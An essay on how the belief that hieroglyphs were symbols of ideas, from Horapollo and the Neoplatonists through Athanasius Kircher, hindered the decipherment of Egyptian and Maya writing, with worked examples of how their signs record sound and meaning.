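# Mistaken theories of what a script is, and how they delayed the decipherment of Egyptian and Maya writing

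## How Egyptian and Maya writing work

Egyptian hieroglyphs and Maya glyphs are largely pictures. Egyptian scribes used hieroglyphs from about 3100 BC to the end of the fourth century AD. Maya scribes, in what is now southern Mexico, Guatemala, Belize and western Honduras, used their glyphs from the third century BC until around the time of the Spanish conquest. The two scripts have no historical connection. In both places the last readers died without passing on the skill, and centuries later scholars had to work out how to read the scripts from the surviving texts.

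Egyptian and Maya writing each record a spoken language, using a mixture of signs for words and signs for sounds. Many of the scholars who failed to decipher them thought the pictures were symbols of ideas, which a wise enough reader could interpret without knowing any particular language. European scholars held this view of Egyptian hieroglyphs for centuries, and leading specialists held a version of it about Maya glyphs for much of the twentieth century. The French scholar Jean-François Champollion deciphered Egyptian writing in the 1820s, and in 1952 the Soviet researcher Yuri Knorozov published the work that made it possible to decipher Maya writing.

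### Kinds of sign

An ideogram is a sign that stands for an idea directly, whatever language the reader speaks. For example, an English speaker may read the crossed-out cigarette on a station wall as "no smoking" or "you can't smoke here", a Finn will read it in Finnish, and all of these readings are correct. A logogram is a sign that stands for a particular word of a particular language. *Introduction to Maya Hieroglyphs* (Kettunen and Helmke 2025), a standard handbook, gives &, % and $ as everyday examples. In an English sentence & stands for "and", so reading it aloud as "also" is a mistake, even though the sense is preserved.

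A phonetic sign stands for a sound or group of sounds, whatever it depicts. The letters of the alphabet are phonetic signs. So are syllabic signs, each of which stands for a syllable, usually a consonant plus a vowel, such as *ma* or *ki*. A set of syllabic signs is called a syllabary. A determinative is an unpronounced sign that shows what kind of thing a word refers to. English has no exact equivalent, though the capital letter that distinguishes Bill the man from bill the invoice serves a slightly similar purpose.

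Pictures can become phonetic signs through the rebus, the use of a picture of one thing to write another word that sounds like its name. Valério and Ferrara (2020), in *Rebus and Acrophony in Invented Writing*, repeat a well-known English example in which a drawing of a bee followed by a drawing of a leaf stands for "belief". A belief is hard to draw, but English speakers can hear the word by saying the two names aloud. Perhaps the earliest recorded case comes from Mesopotamia, where the Sumerian sign for *gi*, "reed", was also used for a verb meaning "reimburse".

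The Egyptologist Stauder (2024) says in *Ancient Egyptian writing among other writing systems* that a whole script could not consist of ideograms. Systems that work by meaning alone, such as traffic signals, serve narrow purposes, whereas writing can record anything a speaker can say. Every script that people invented without knowing of an earlier one mixes signs for words with signs for sounds.

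### Egyptian hieroglyphs

Egyptian scribes wrote the consonants of a word and generally left out the vowels. This suited the language because in Egyptian, as in Arabic, the consonants carry the basic meaning and the vowels change with the grammar, rather as English *sing*, *sang* and *sung* share *s-ng*. Each phonetic sign therefore stands for one, two or three consonants. A picture of a mouth stands for *r*, the plan of a house for *p* and *r* together, and a picture of a heart and windpipe for *n*, *f* and *r*, the consonants of the word for "good". Egyptologists put an *e* between the consonants to make the words pronounceable, which gives "per" and "nefer", but the real vowels are mostly uncertain. Some two dozen signs stand for single consonants, and scribes could have spelled every word in the language with those alone, but they never chose to.

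Stauder (2020), in *Scripts*, compares two uses of the Egyptian house sign. A short stroke beside the sign marks it as a logogram for *pr*, "house". The verb "go out" also contains *p* and *r*, and scribes wrote it with the house, then the mouth, then a pair of walking legs. Here the house is a rebus, used for its sound. The mouth repeats the *r* to confirm that the house should be read phonetically. The legs are a determinative, an unpronounced sign that marks words of movement.

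Someone determined to find ideas in the pictures could get this word's meaning right for the wrong reason, by reading the house and the pair of legs as a person leaving home. They would have to invent an explanation for the mouth.

A longer spelling shows the usual order of the parts. The verb *wʿr*, "flee" (the raised mark stands for a throat consonant that English lacks), takes five signs:

- a quail chick, for *w*
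- a forearm, for *ʿ*
- a mouth, for *r*
- a leg, which narrows the meaning
- a pair of walking legs, which places the word among verbs of movement

In an Egyptian word, signs for sound come before signs for meaning, and the more specific sign for meaning comes before the more general one. Scribes put no spaces between words, so a determinative at the end also helped the reader see where a word stopped. Most spellings mix sound and meaning, but scribes wrote "name" and the name of the god Ptah with phonetic signs only, and often wrote "face" and "town" with logograms alone.

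The pictures were sometimes related to the meaning, which makes the old error easier to forgive. The ear sign appears in the words for "ear", "hear" and "be deaf", and Stauder is willing to call such a sign an ideogram. Even in these words, scribes added phonetic signs to show which one they meant, such as an *m* for "hear" and a *j* and a *d* for "be deaf". The flamingo stands for *dšr*, "flamingo", and also appears in the words for "red" and for the desert, literally "the red one". A theory that ignored sound altogether would therefore still sometimes give a correct meaning. The goose that scribes used to write "son" became the most famous case.

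Spelling was also flexible. Zender (2017), in *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, notes that the Egyptian word for "good" could be written with the *nfr* sign alone, or with that sign plus *r*, plus *f* and *r*, or plus all three consonants. The word and its pronunciation are the same in all four spellings, but an interpreter who assumes that each sign stands for an idea will expect four different meanings and read them into the text.

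### Maya glyphs

Maya scribes had the same habit. Their script is logosyllabic, meaning it mixes logograms with syllabic signs, and a scribe could usually choose how much of each to use. To show this mix, scholars transliterate logograms in capitals and syllabic signs in lower case, with hyphens between the signs.

The usual example is the word *balam*, "jaguar". A scribe could write it with one logogram, a jaguar's head (BALAM). He could add a syllabic sign as a guide to the ending (BALAM-ma), the beginning (ba-BALAM), or both (ba-BALAM-ma). He could also spell the word with syllabic signs alone (ba-la-ma). Kettunen and Helmke's examples include two carved lintels from Yaxchilan, a ruined Maya city in Mexico, that bear the same royal name, which English-language books render as Bird Jaguar. One lintel has the jaguar sign alone, and the other adds *ma*.

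The last *a* of ba-la-ma is silent. Most Mayan words end in a consonant, but every syllabic sign ends in a vowel, so scribes had to write an extra vowel, which readers dropped. Very often the silent vowel repeats the one before it. Scribes likewise wrote *witz*, "mountain", as WITZ, wi-WITZ or wi-tzi, where the final *i* is silent.

Scribes added signs that a fluent reader hardly needed partly to avoid ambiguity. Similar-looking heads could stand for the god Chahk or for the royal title Kalomte', and a small *ki* beside the head showed that it meant Chahk, which ends in *k*. The sign for *tun*, "stone", could also be the syllabic sign *ku*, so scribes often attached a *ni* when they meant "stone". Their choices also depended on space and taste, since a scribe might run short of room or not want to carve the same thing twice.

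Maya writing is bewildering to someone who cannot read it. About 200 syllabic signs cover only some 80 syllables, so several unrelated pictures can stand for the same sound. The words for "snake", "four" and "sky" are all pronounced the same (*chan*, or *kan* in some of the languages), but each has its own logogram, so the choice of sign shows which word is meant when the sound does not. Valério and Ferrara trace the syllabic sign *ka* to *kay*, a word for "fish", with its weak final consonant dropped, but the sign could help to spell any word containing *ka*.

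Unlike Egyptian phonetic signs, Maya syllabic signs include the vowels, so a Maya spelling gives a fuller record of pronunciation. Maya writing also has no determinatives, according to Stauder. The handbook is slightly more cautious. It discusses the example that scholars cite most often, the frame around the signs for the days of the calendar, but it also reports a proposal that the frame was itself a word, *k'in*, "day", and therefore not a determinative.

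Maya texts normally run in double columns, left to right and top to bottom. A typical sentence gives the date, then the verb, then the person who acted. The dates can take up most of an inscription.

### The languages and the last readers

Egyptians wrote their language in hieroglyphs and in two faster handwritten scripts that grew out of them, hieratic and, later, demotic. By early Roman times Greek had replaced all three for most business, and the native scripts were used mainly in temples, where priests made the spellings more and more elaborate. State funding for the temples ended at about the same time as trained readers became too few to keep the scripts in use. The last dated hieroglyphic inscription is a graffito of AD 394 at Philae, a temple island in the far south, and the last dated demotic text, also from Philae, is from AD 452.

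The Egyptian language outlived its old scripts. Its last stage is Coptic, which Egyptian Christians wrote in the Greek alphabet with six or seven extra letters from demotic, and which survives in the worship of the Coptic Church. Europeans who wanted to read hieroglyphs could therefore use a late form of the right language, if they thought language was relevant to the script. They also had many texts to study. The hieroglyphic and hieratic texts known today, on temple and tomb walls, coffins and papyrus, total about five million words. After 1799 they also had the Rosetta Stone, which has one text in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek.

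Most Maya inscriptions record a language called Classic Mayan. Its closest living relative is Ch'orti', spoken near the ruins of Copan, on the border between Guatemala and Honduras. The script went out of use around the Spanish conquest, though Kettunen and Helmke think scribes may have kept using it into the seventeenth century in places beyond Spanish control, such as Tayasal in northern Guatemala. Spanish missionaries destroyed many Maya books. One of these missionaries, Diego de Landa, also wrote down a supposed Maya alphabet.

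Four readable Maya books survive, all from the last centuries before Spanish rule was complete. Archaeologists have found older books in graves, but the tropical climate had reduced them to lumps of plaster and pigment. Roughly 5,000 Maya texts are known in all, most on pottery and stone from the Classic period, AD 200 to 900.

Some six million people still speak about thirty Mayan languages. Zender argues that scholars will therefore never understand Old Egyptian, which has only one distant descendant, Coptic, as well as they can understand Classic Mayan. By the handbook's estimate, scholars now know the sound of about 80 percent of Maya signs and are sure of the meaning of about 60 percent.

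### What kind of thing is a sign?

Zender, adapting a list by the Mayanist Michael Coe, gives five conditions for a successful decipherment. The first is knowing the type of script, that is, whether the signs are letters, syllables or a mixture of words and sounds. The number of different signs is a useful clue. The other four are enough texts, a known language, knowledge of the culture and, ideally, a translation.

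This condition is awkward because scholars must make an assumption about it before they can read anything, and that assumption affects how useful the other materials are. Take the jaguar's head with the little *ma* beside it. A scholar who believes the signs are ideograms will ask what jaguars meant to the Maya and look for another idea in the sign beside the head, and a dictionary of a Mayan language will be of little help. A scholar who believes the signs are letters will read the head as one sound and the small sign as another, and get gibberish. Only a scholar who allows for a mixture of word signs and sound signs has a reason to look up the word for "jaguar", notice that it ends in *m*, and try *ma* in the next word where the small sign occurs.

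The mixture was not obvious either. Stauder points out that scholars in the early nineteenth century commonly took a script to be either alphabetic or symbolic. Chinese was the only mixed script they knew, and they widely misunderstood it. To read the hieroglyphs, scholars first had to decide, knowingly or not, whether a sign stood for an idea, a word, a sound, or sometimes one and sometimes another. Most chose between two wrong answers, that the script was alphabetic or that it was symbolic.

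## Horapollo and the reading of hieroglyphs as symbols

The idea that hieroglyphs were symbols came from Greek and Roman authors. None of those whose works survive could read the script, but most lived while Egyptian priests still wrote it, and some of what they reported was correct. European scholars who later studied hieroglyphs had no better sources.

### Greek and Roman authors on sound

The historian Diodorus Siculus, in the first century BC, denied that hieroglyphs write sounds. In the passage that Thuault translates in *Egyptian Hieroglyphs in Classical Works, between Pride and Prejudice*, Diodorus says that the meaning comes from the objects the signs depict and from their metaphorical senses, which readers learn by long practice, and not from an arrangement of syllables. He gives the example of a falcon, which stands for anything swift because it is probably the fastest bird.

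The Greek essayist Plutarch, writing around AD 100, was less consistent. He reports that the Egyptians write the name of the god Osiris with an eye and a sceptre, and the sky, which never grows old, with a heart above a fire. But he also reports a derivation of Osiris's name from two Egyptian words, *os*, "many", and *iri*, "eye". He credits the Egyptians with an alphabet of twenty-five letters, as Wildish (2012) notes in *Hieroglyphic Semantics in Late Antiquity*, but it is unclear whether he meant hieroglyphs or the everyday demotic script. Elsewhere Plutarch laughs at a companion who takes a carved child on a lotus flower for a symbol of the sunrise. Thuault suspects he may have been laughing at the Egyptians rather than at symbolic interpretation.

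Clement of Alexandria, a Christian theologian writing around AD 200, came closest to the truth. He distinguished three Egyptian scripts and divided hieroglyphs into signs that represent sounds and signs that work as symbols. Some of the symbols simply picture what they mean, as a sun does for "sun", and others are figurative or allegorical. He mentioned the phonetic signs only in passing and focused on the symbols. Wildish calls the scheme perhaps the most sophisticated in the classical sources, but so brief that scholars still argue over it. One of Clement's symbols is a fish for hatred. Thuault points out that scribes did sometimes end the word for "abomination" with a picture of a barbel, as a determinative, so Clement or his informant knew something about how the Egyptians used the sign.

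In the fourth century, the Roman historian Ammianus Marcellinus came close to describing a logogram. He wrote that one character stood for a single name or word, and sometimes for a whole thought. He said that a bee meant "king" because a ruler needs both sweetness and a sting. The bee sign does stand for *bity*, a title of the king of Lower Egypt, and the Egyptian word for honey, *bit*, sounds much like it.

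In the third century, the philosopher Plotinus founded Neoplatonism, a school that took visible things to be images of a higher reality that only the mind can grasp. He argued that ordinary letters represent sounds and spell out a thought piece by piece, whereas the Egyptian sages drew one image for each thing, which the viewer understood all at once. His follower Iamblichus told readers of hieroglyphs to leave behind what they imagined and heard, and to rise to the intellectual truth. Diodorus had treated the supposed lack of syllables as just a fact about how Egyptians wrote, but the Neoplatonists thought it made hieroglyphs better than Greek, and a scholar who believed that had no reason to learn Egyptian.

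### The Hieroglyphica

*The Hieroglyphica*, a late work, is the only ancient book about hieroglyphs that survives complete. According to its heading, Horapollo wrote it in Egyptian and a man named Philip, otherwise unknown, translated it into Greek. Two Horapollos are known, a grandfather and a grandson, and Wildish follows the scholars who identify the author as the grandson. The younger man came from a family of pagan intellectuals and ran a school in Alexandria in the late fifth century, at least eighty years after the last dated hieroglyphic inscription. The authorities arrested and tortured him during a persecution of pagans under the emperor Zeno. Grafton (1993), in his *Foreword* to an English translation, adds that he eventually converted to Christianity.

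The claim that the book had an Egyptian original is doubtful. Some scholars have taken "Egyptian" to mean Coptic, and at least nine of the thirteen words that the book labels Egyptian are recognisably Coptic. But some of the explanations depend on Greek puns that make no sense in Coptic, and Wildish and Grafton think the author wrote in Greek.

Modern editions divide the work into 70 short chapters in Book One and 119 in Book Two, which together assign 240 meanings to 186 signs. Nearly every entry gives an idea, the picture the Egyptians are said to draw for it, and the reason for that picture. Book One has the better information. Philip admits at the start of Book Two that he added unexplained signs from other copies, and many of the reasons in that book come from Greek lore about animals.

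### Three entries

According to Book One, chapter 53 of *Hieroglyphics of Horapollo*, Alexander Turner Cory's English version of 1840, the Egyptians write "son" with a *chenalopex*, a kind of goose, because this bird is exceptionally fond of its offspring. If hunters chase a family of them, the parents give themselves up so that the young can escape.

Horapollo's meaning is right. The bird in the inscriptions is a pintail duck, and scribes used it for "son" because the duck's name and the word for "son" shared the consonants that Egyptologists write as *sꜣ* and pronounce "sa", not because of how ducks treat their ducklings. A common spelling is the duck, a short stroke and a seated man. Eco, in *The Egyptian Alphabet, 2*, observes that Horapollo tells much the same story of family devotion about the stork and the hoopoe, which suggests he was combining several sources without comparing them.

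In chapter 11, Horapollo says that a vulture can mean a mother, sight, a boundary, foreknowledge, a year, the sky, a compassionate person, either of two goddesses, or the sum of two drachmas. He says it means "mother" because there are no male vultures, and the female conceives by opening herself to the north wind for five days. It means "year" because she then spends 120 days pregnant, 120 rearing her young and 120 looking after herself, which with the five days of conception makes 365.

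"Mother" is again correct. The vulture sign stood for the consonants *m*, *w* and *t*, and the Egyptian for "mother" is *mwt*. This case is less straightforward than the duck, because the ordinary Egyptian word for a vulture was *nrt*, so the sign cannot be a simple pun on the bird's usual name. The Egyptians also connected vultures with motherhood, and in an Egyptian tale preserved on a papyrus of the second century AD, a vulture describes her species as having no males. Horapollo was probably repeating a real Egyptian belief, but he would not have learned from it that the sign had a pronunciation.

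The meaning "sight" seems to come from confusing two vulture signs. The second sign, a vulture with a straighter back, stands for the single consonant *ꜣ*, and scribes used it in spelling the verb "see". Someone seems to have noticed the vulture in that word, mistaken it for the first sign, and explained both by the bird's keen eyes.

In chapter 26, Horapollo says the Egyptians draw a hare for "opening" because a hare always has its eyes open. In a footnote to the entry in *The Hieroglyphics of Horapollo*, Cory records that the Egyptologist Wilkinson had also found the sign meaning "opening". It can have this meaning because the sign stands for the consonants *w* and *n*, and *wn* is the Egyptian verb "open". But according to Wikipedia's *Hare (hieroglyph)*, the sign is also used to write the verb "exist" and appears in the name of King Unas. Horapollo's explanation doesn't account for these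 two uses, which also come from the consonants *wn*.

Each of these glosses would match a translated text, but each rests on a mistake about how the sign works. Champollion compared Horapollo's meanings with real hieroglyphs in 1824. Of the seventy things described in Book One, he had so far found only thirty among the hieroglyphs, and only thirteen of those seemed to have the meaning Horapollo gave. The goose, the vulture and the hare are all among the thirteen. *Review* (Quack 2025), a notice of a volume on European ideas about Egypt, repeats Champollion's count. A symbolist could fairly have counted all thirteen as confirmations. To see that the theory was wrong, he would have had to look at the same sign in other words and check whether Horapollo's reason for its meaning still applied.

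Horapollo knew that the sound of an Egyptian word could matter. He explains that a hawk can mean "soul" because its Egyptian name, *baieth*, combines *bai*, "soul", with *eth*, "heart". But he treats this as wisdom about hawks and souls, and never asks whether the picture might simply stand for sounds.

### Reading a sentence with Horapollo

Nobody made progress with the thirteen good entries. Quack remarks that before the nineteenth century no European scholar read a single hieroglyphic inscription correctly, even with the ancient descriptions available.

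One problem was that Horapollo covered only a fraction of the script. The standard modern list for classical Egyptian has 743 signs, while he describes 186, many of which are not on any monument. Some are hardly signs at all. For example, he reports that the Egyptians write "dumbness" with the number 1,095, the days in three years, because he believes a child who has not spoken by then has an impediment.

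A bigger problem is that Horapollo treats signs one at a time. He quotes no inscription and says nothing about word order, grammar, or how one sign affects the next. He gives the vulture ten meanings but no rule for choosing among them. If every sign had ten meanings, a line of five signs would have 100,000 readings, and an interpreter could pick whichever seemed most profound.

Wildish works through a word that shows what such a reader was up against. The usual spelling of *nḫt*, "strong", has five signs:

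- a ripple of water, for *n*
- a branch, for *ḫt*
- a placenta, repeating the *ḫ* (a sound like the *ch* in "loch")
- a loaf of bread, repeating the *t*
- a forearm holding a stick, the determinative for force and effort

A reader who reads the signs as symbols of ideas will learn something useful from the arm, but the other four signs will make him think of water, wood, birth and food. The more carefully he interprets those four, the further he gets from the word. The two that only repeat a consonant mislead him as much as the others.

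### What Horapollo was trying to do

The Egyptologist Alan Gardiner, author of a 1927 grammar used by generations of students, complained of Horapollo's "grotesque allegorical reasons". Wildish thinks this applies the wrong standard. He argues that Horapollo was doing philosophy in the late Platonist manner, not trying to recover what scribes had meant. Horapollo started from the creature in the picture, moved to the concept it falls under, and then to the divine or cosmic cause behind that concept. On this view, the reason given for a sign creates its meaning rather than uncovering a hidden one.

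Horapollo's family background makes a Platonic purpose plausible. His uncle Heraiscus dedicated a book to Proclus, the leading Neoplatonist of the day, and Proclus reportedly admitted that Heraiscus knew things he did not. Wildish concedes that the evidence does not prove such a purpose, and claims only that it rules out judging the book purely as Egyptology or natural history.

That seems fair to Horapollo, but it goes too far as a description of his book. The entries make factual claims about what the Egyptians do when they want to write something, and many of those claims are false. The heading of Book Two also presents it as a "sound account" of writing among the Egyptians. Grafton reports a gentler reading that needs no special theory of meaning. It compares Horapollo to the writers of mixed descent in the Americas who had to force a shattered native culture into European forms to save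 what they could of it.

There is also some evidence that Horapollo's kinds of explanation were partly Egyptian. Priests of the Roman period compiled handbooks of signs, and some of these explained signs through myths about the gods. Late temple inscriptions were also full of learned play with spelling. Horapollo says that an ibis means "heart", and Quack confirms that scribes did sometimes write "heart" with an ibis. But Quack is unpersuaded by a recent attempt to trace the Greek of this entry to an Egyptian alliteration, because it relies on the wrong Egyptian words.

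### Arabic authors who allowed for sound

European scholars did not see the *Hieroglyphica* until the fifteenth century. By then, several authors writing in Arabic had accepted that a hieroglyph could work phonetically as well as symbolically, which European scholars would not generally accept for centuries. Ibn Wahshiyya, in the ninth or tenth century, wrote a treatise with tables of many scripts, including hieroglyphs. Abu al-Qasim al-Iraqi, in the thirteenth or fourteenth, copied an Egyptian text and gave sound values to several signs.

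Modern researchers disagree about how much medieval Arabic scholars could read of the Egyptian scripts. The Egyptologist Okasha El-Daly argues that their tables give the correct meaning of many signs. Tara Stephan, a historian of the medieval Islamic world, replies that he "vastly overemphasizes" Ibn Wahshiyya's accuracy. Quack points out that another medieval text El-Daly discusses, an Arabic account of the three Egyptian scripts, derives from a Greek life of Pythagoras. El-Daly did not notice this, and the account is therefore not evidence of knowledge handed down in Egypt. Quack adds that descriptions of that kind did not enable Arabic scholars to read even one word correctly.

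Arabic scholars lived among the monuments and knew that Coptic, which many Egyptians still spoke in Ibn Wahshiyya's time, was related to the old language. If El-Daly is right about the tables, they also identified some signs correctly. Yet no surviving work contains a translated inscription that others could check. Decipherment required recognizing that signs could represent sounds, but also working out which sound went with which sign.

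### The Renaissance and the obelisks

In June 1419 the Florentine traveller Cristoforo Buondelmonti bought a manuscript of the *Hieroglyphica* on the Greek island of Andros, and by about 1422 scholars in Italy knew of it. They already knew Ammianus's explanation of the bee sign, and Grafton describes how well the two texts fitted together. The architect Leon Battista Alberti concluded that hieroglyphs were a universal language of symbols, which could never be lost because anyone could work it out, although nobody at the time could.

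In 1499 the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius published the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a romance illustrated with invented hieroglyphs. In 1505 he printed the Greek text of Horapollo in one volume with Aesop's fables, and about thirty more editions followed. Filippo Fasanini, who translated Horapollo into Latin, advised that anyone who had learned the properties of animals from Aristotle and others would eventually understand the signs. In 1556 Pierio Valeriano published an enormous commentary that added parallels from across Greek and Roman literature to Horapollo's brief entries. None of this work required knowledge of the Egyptian language.

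Europeans also wrote with Horapollo's system. Albrecht Dürer designed a gigantic woodcut arch for the emperor Maximilian that includes a message about kingship made up of pictures from Horapollo. Educated viewers could read it because they had the same book as the designer. Valeriano's readers could therefore see many hieroglyphs that really were symbols, though all of these were modern, and this must have made the theory look sounder.

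It also shaped how scholars interpreted old carvings. Giovanni Nanni, a Dominican friar, mistook a medieval carving in the cathedral of Viterbo for a hieroglyphic inscription by Osiris, and relied largely on Diodorus to interpret it. Ammianus also quotes a Greek translation of the text on a real obelisk, which consists of praise for a king named Ramesses. That could have given scholars a different idea of what to expect, but they mostly looked for theology and moral wisdom, as the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher would in the seventeenth century.

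One of the monuments that excited them was a broken obelisk of the Roman emperor Domitian on the Appian Way outside Rome, later set up by the sculptor Bernini in the Piazza Navona. The scholar Poggio Bracciolini, who had rediscovered Ammianus's history, learned from Ammianus and Horapollo that the birds and beasts on the obelisk were the letters of the ancient Egyptians, but he could not read them. In the part of the text that Thuault transcribes, the signs spell out by sound the Greek words for "Emperor Caesar Domitian Augustus".

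## Kircher's hieroglyphic translations and his Coptic scholarship

About two centuries after Poggio failed to read Domitian's obelisk, Athanasius Kircher published a Latin translation of its inscriptions. Kircher (1602–1680) was a German Jesuit who taught in Rome and wrote on magnetism, volcanoes, music, China and many other subjects. He had first seen hieroglyphs in 1628, in a book at Speyer. Around 1647 Pope Innocent X decided to put up the broken obelisk in front of his family's palace on the Piazza Navona, and asked Kircher to see to the fragments and explain the inscriptions. Kircher published his explanation in 1650 as *Obeliscus Pamphilius*, named after the pope's family, the Pamphili. His *Oedipus Aegyptiacus* (1652–1655) covered almost every hieroglyphic inscription then known in Europe.

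Kircher's hieroglyphic translations are wrong throughout. But he also wrote the first grammar of Coptic in a European language, and he argued, correctly, that Coptic was the language of the ancient Egyptians. He made almost no use of Coptic in his translations because he did not think that hieroglyphs represented a language.

### What Kircher thought the obelisks said

Kircher believed that all true wisdom went back to Adam, as the historian Daniel Stolzenberg explains in *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx* (2013). In Kircher's account, God and the angels taught Adam, and Noah's family carried the knowledge through the Flood, which Kircher dated to 2394 BC. Noah's son Ham then corrupted it with magic, but an Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus, later recovered the pure version and invented hieroglyphs to preserve it. Kircher therefore expected to find Christian doctrine anticipated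 on Egyptian monuments, and he found the Trinity in the myth of Isis and Osiris.

In *Oedipus Aegyptiacus*, Kircher defined a hieroglyph as a symbol of a sacred thing, carved in stone. Winand (2022) translates the whole definition in *Athanasius Kircher et le déchiffrement des hiéroglyphes*. Kircher wrote that the Egyptians carved the properties of the divine nature, the ranks of angels and spirits, and the rites of purification, and not histories or the praises of kings, as many people wrongly supposed. His definition thus excluded what the obelisks really contain. He believed that for everyday matters the Egyptians used a different script, the Coptic alphabet, alongside the hieroglyphs.

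Like Plotinus, Kircher held that hieroglyphs reach the mind without passing through speech. Eco quotes him as saying that symbols "cannot be translated by words", but Kircher still translated the hieroglyphs into Latin.

In one respect, Kircher was more careful than the Renaissance scholars before him. He thought a decipherer needed as many real inscriptions as possible and everything known about Egypt, from its climate to its customs. He got drawings from correspondents in Istanbul and Alexandria. But he had no way to tell Egyptian objects from Roman imitations, and he treated texts carved many centuries apart as if one school of priests had written them all.

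### One cartouche, sign by sign

In *Athanasius Kircher und die Kenntnis vom Alten Ägypten* (2002), the Egyptologist Horst Beinlich worked out how Kircher turned signs into sentences. Kircher gave each sign a fixed symbolic meaning, wrote the meanings down in order, and joined them with verbs and prepositions of his own. Some meanings came straight from the picture, such as "vigilance" for an eye. He needed pages of argument to reach others. For example, he derived the Coptic letter zeta from a picture of a snake, explained the letter's name as "life", and so read every snake as "life".

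A common Egyptian formula means "words spoken by Osiris" and introduces a speech by the god. Kircher's values for its signs were these:

| Sign | What it does in Egyptian | Kircher's value |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | part of "words spoken" | life |
| Stick | part of "words spoken" | club, so mastery |
| Reed leaf | part of "by" | Typhon, the enemy of Osiris |
| Ripple of water | part of "by" | water |
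| Eye | part of the name Osiris | vigilance |
| Sign for a god | determinative | Anubis |
| Throne | part of the name Osiris | altar |

Kircher's translation reads: the life of things, after the defeat of Typhon, the moisture of nature, through the vigilance of Anubis, after sacrifices. Beinlich remarks that a reader can easily make this a sentence by inserting "is", though it will be no clearer.

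Kircher did the same with a cartouche on Domitian's obelisk, on page 557 of *Obeliscus Pamphilius*. The cartouche has seven signs in a vertical column, beginning with a bird and ending with a lion lying down. Kircher did not know which direction hieroglyphs run, but he happened to take these in the right order because they go down the stone. He seems to have thought the oval ring was the edge of a sacred tablet, a kind of amulet, since he headed it "sacred table".

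Kircher put numbers in his Latin sentence to show which part came from which sign. He read the bird as Osiris, the next signs as "fertility and all vegetation" and then "power of generation", and a mouth further down as "heaven". He read the lion as Mophta, a divine being whose name he had worked out for lion-shaped figures in general. He supplied the connections himself. In the resulting translation, Osiris is the author of fertility and all plant life, and holy Mophta draws Osiris's generative power from heaven into his own kingdom.

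The seven signs spell *ꜣ-w-t-k-r-t-r*, or *autokrator*, the Greek word for the Roman title *imperator*, "emperor". The bird is the *a*, and the mouth and the lion are both *r*. A second cartouche contains the accompanying name. Bourgois (2024), in *Les inscriptions de l'obélisque de Domitien (piazza Navona)*, translates the sequence as the emperor, son of the sun god Re, lord of crowns, Caesar Domitian. According to other parts of the inscription, Domitian put up the obelisk for the people to see and received the throne from his father Vespasian, although he had succeeded his brother Titus. The inscription is political praise of a ruler, which Kircher had said the Egyptians never carved on obelisks.

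Kircher's engraving was good enough for Champollion to use in 1822. Eco notes that Champollion read the title and name on it as "Emperor" and "Caesar Domitian Augustus", although he took the lion for an *l*.

### Why Kircher could not discover his mistake

A scholar who guesses that the mouth sign stands for *r* has to read it as *r* wherever it appears, for example in the word "Caesar" in the next cartouche. If the guess is wrong, the next word will probably come out as nonsense. Kircher also gave each sign a fairly constant meaning, but reading "heaven" in another inscription only produced another sentence about heaven. He could choose how the ideas related to each other, so a snake with a ripple of water could be "the water of life" or "the life of water", depending on the signs around it.

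Variations in Egyptian spelling would have exposed the problem if Kircher had suspected that two different groups of signs might be the same word. Beinlich's *Zu Adolf Ermans Kritik an Athanasius Kircher* (2020) compares Kircher's cartouche with two other spellings of *autokrator*, both of which end with a mouth where Kircher's has a lion. With the meanings Kircher gave the signs, these spellings would mention heaven twice and Mophta not at all. The same title would have expressed a different doctrine each time a scribe varied the spelling, but Kircher would have taken the variants for different texts.

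Kircher's translations could also look just as convincing when he made large mistakes about what he was translating. He divided Domitian's obelisk into twenty-four sections, six to a face, and Winand points out that one of the cuts separates "as far as" from "the rays of the sun". Kircher treated two different birds in the same section as one, and split a single gate into two signs. On a stone dedicated to the god Nefertem, he started from the wrong end and included two feathers that belong to a picture, taking them for basins of water. In Beinlich's reconstruction of the resulting reading, a priest prays before a temple for the Nile flood to go away and the sun to shine again. The text actually begins by praising Nefertem.

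Stolzenberg's most extravagant example is Kircher's translation of an obelisk of Ramesses II, now in the garden of the Villa Celimontana in Rome. The inscription consists of the king's names and titles. Kircher's translation is eight sentences long and describes Osiris flowing down through a series of worlds, a spirit of many forms who needs help from Isis, and two sacred tables that secure the benefits. The tables are probably Kircher's reading of the two cartouches that contain the king's names.

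The one piece of outside evidence was Hermapion's Greek translation of an obelisk, which Ammianus quotes. Kircher's patron Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc, a French collector and scholar, told him that it was worth more than the oriental authors Kircher preferred. Kircher discussed it for several pages and rejected it. He argued that obelisks could not contain the deeds of kings because the hieroglyphic doctrine was obscure, mysterious and far beyond ordinary people. He also asked where anyone could find King Ramesses among the oxen, arms and eagles on the stone. He conceded only that the translation might belong to a different monument.

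Winand thinks Hermapion's version could have been a solid starting point for decipherment. That may be generous, since the translation is loose, but Kircher could at least have learned from it what sort of thing the Egyptians wrote on obelisks. He dismissed it because of his own theory of what the inscriptions said, though it was the only translation that could have corrected that theory.

Meanwhile, Kircher had what looked like a great success. Antiquities dealers held some missing pieces of Domitian's obelisk. By his own account, they challenged him to say what was carved on them, and he got it right. Beinlich thinks that Kircher had noticed recurring sequences of signs and used them to fill in the gaps, which required careful observation but not the ability to read hieroglyphs. Kircher credited the grace of God. He also had a sculptor restore damaged parts of two faces of the obelisk.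 Bourgois calls the results somewhat fanciful, but no one at the time could have known that.

### The Coptic books

Kircher learned Coptic from manuscripts that the Italian traveller Pietro Della Valle had brought back from Egypt. They included parts of the Bible, along with five grammars and two word lists that explained the northern dialect of Coptic in Arabic. Thomas Obicini, the scholar who was to publish them, died in 1632, and Peiresc arranged for Kircher to take over. In 1636 Kircher published *Prodromus Coptus sive Aegyptiacus*, an introduction to the language that ends with the Lord's Prayer and the Hail Mary in Coptic. *Lingua Aegyptiaca Restituta*, with a grammar and vocabulary, followed in 1643.

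European scholars at the time were unsure what Coptic was, and many thought it was related to other Near Eastern languages. Kircher maintained that it was the language of the pharaohs. Some of his reasons were poor, such as his beliefs that Coptic was perhaps second in age only to Hebrew and that Hermes Trismegistus must have written in it. But he also tested the idea in a sound way, by comparing Coptic with the Egyptian words that ancient authors had recorded. The Jewish historian Josephus, for instance, says that the Egyptians called water *mo*, and Kircher's word lists gave the Coptic for "water" as *mōou*.

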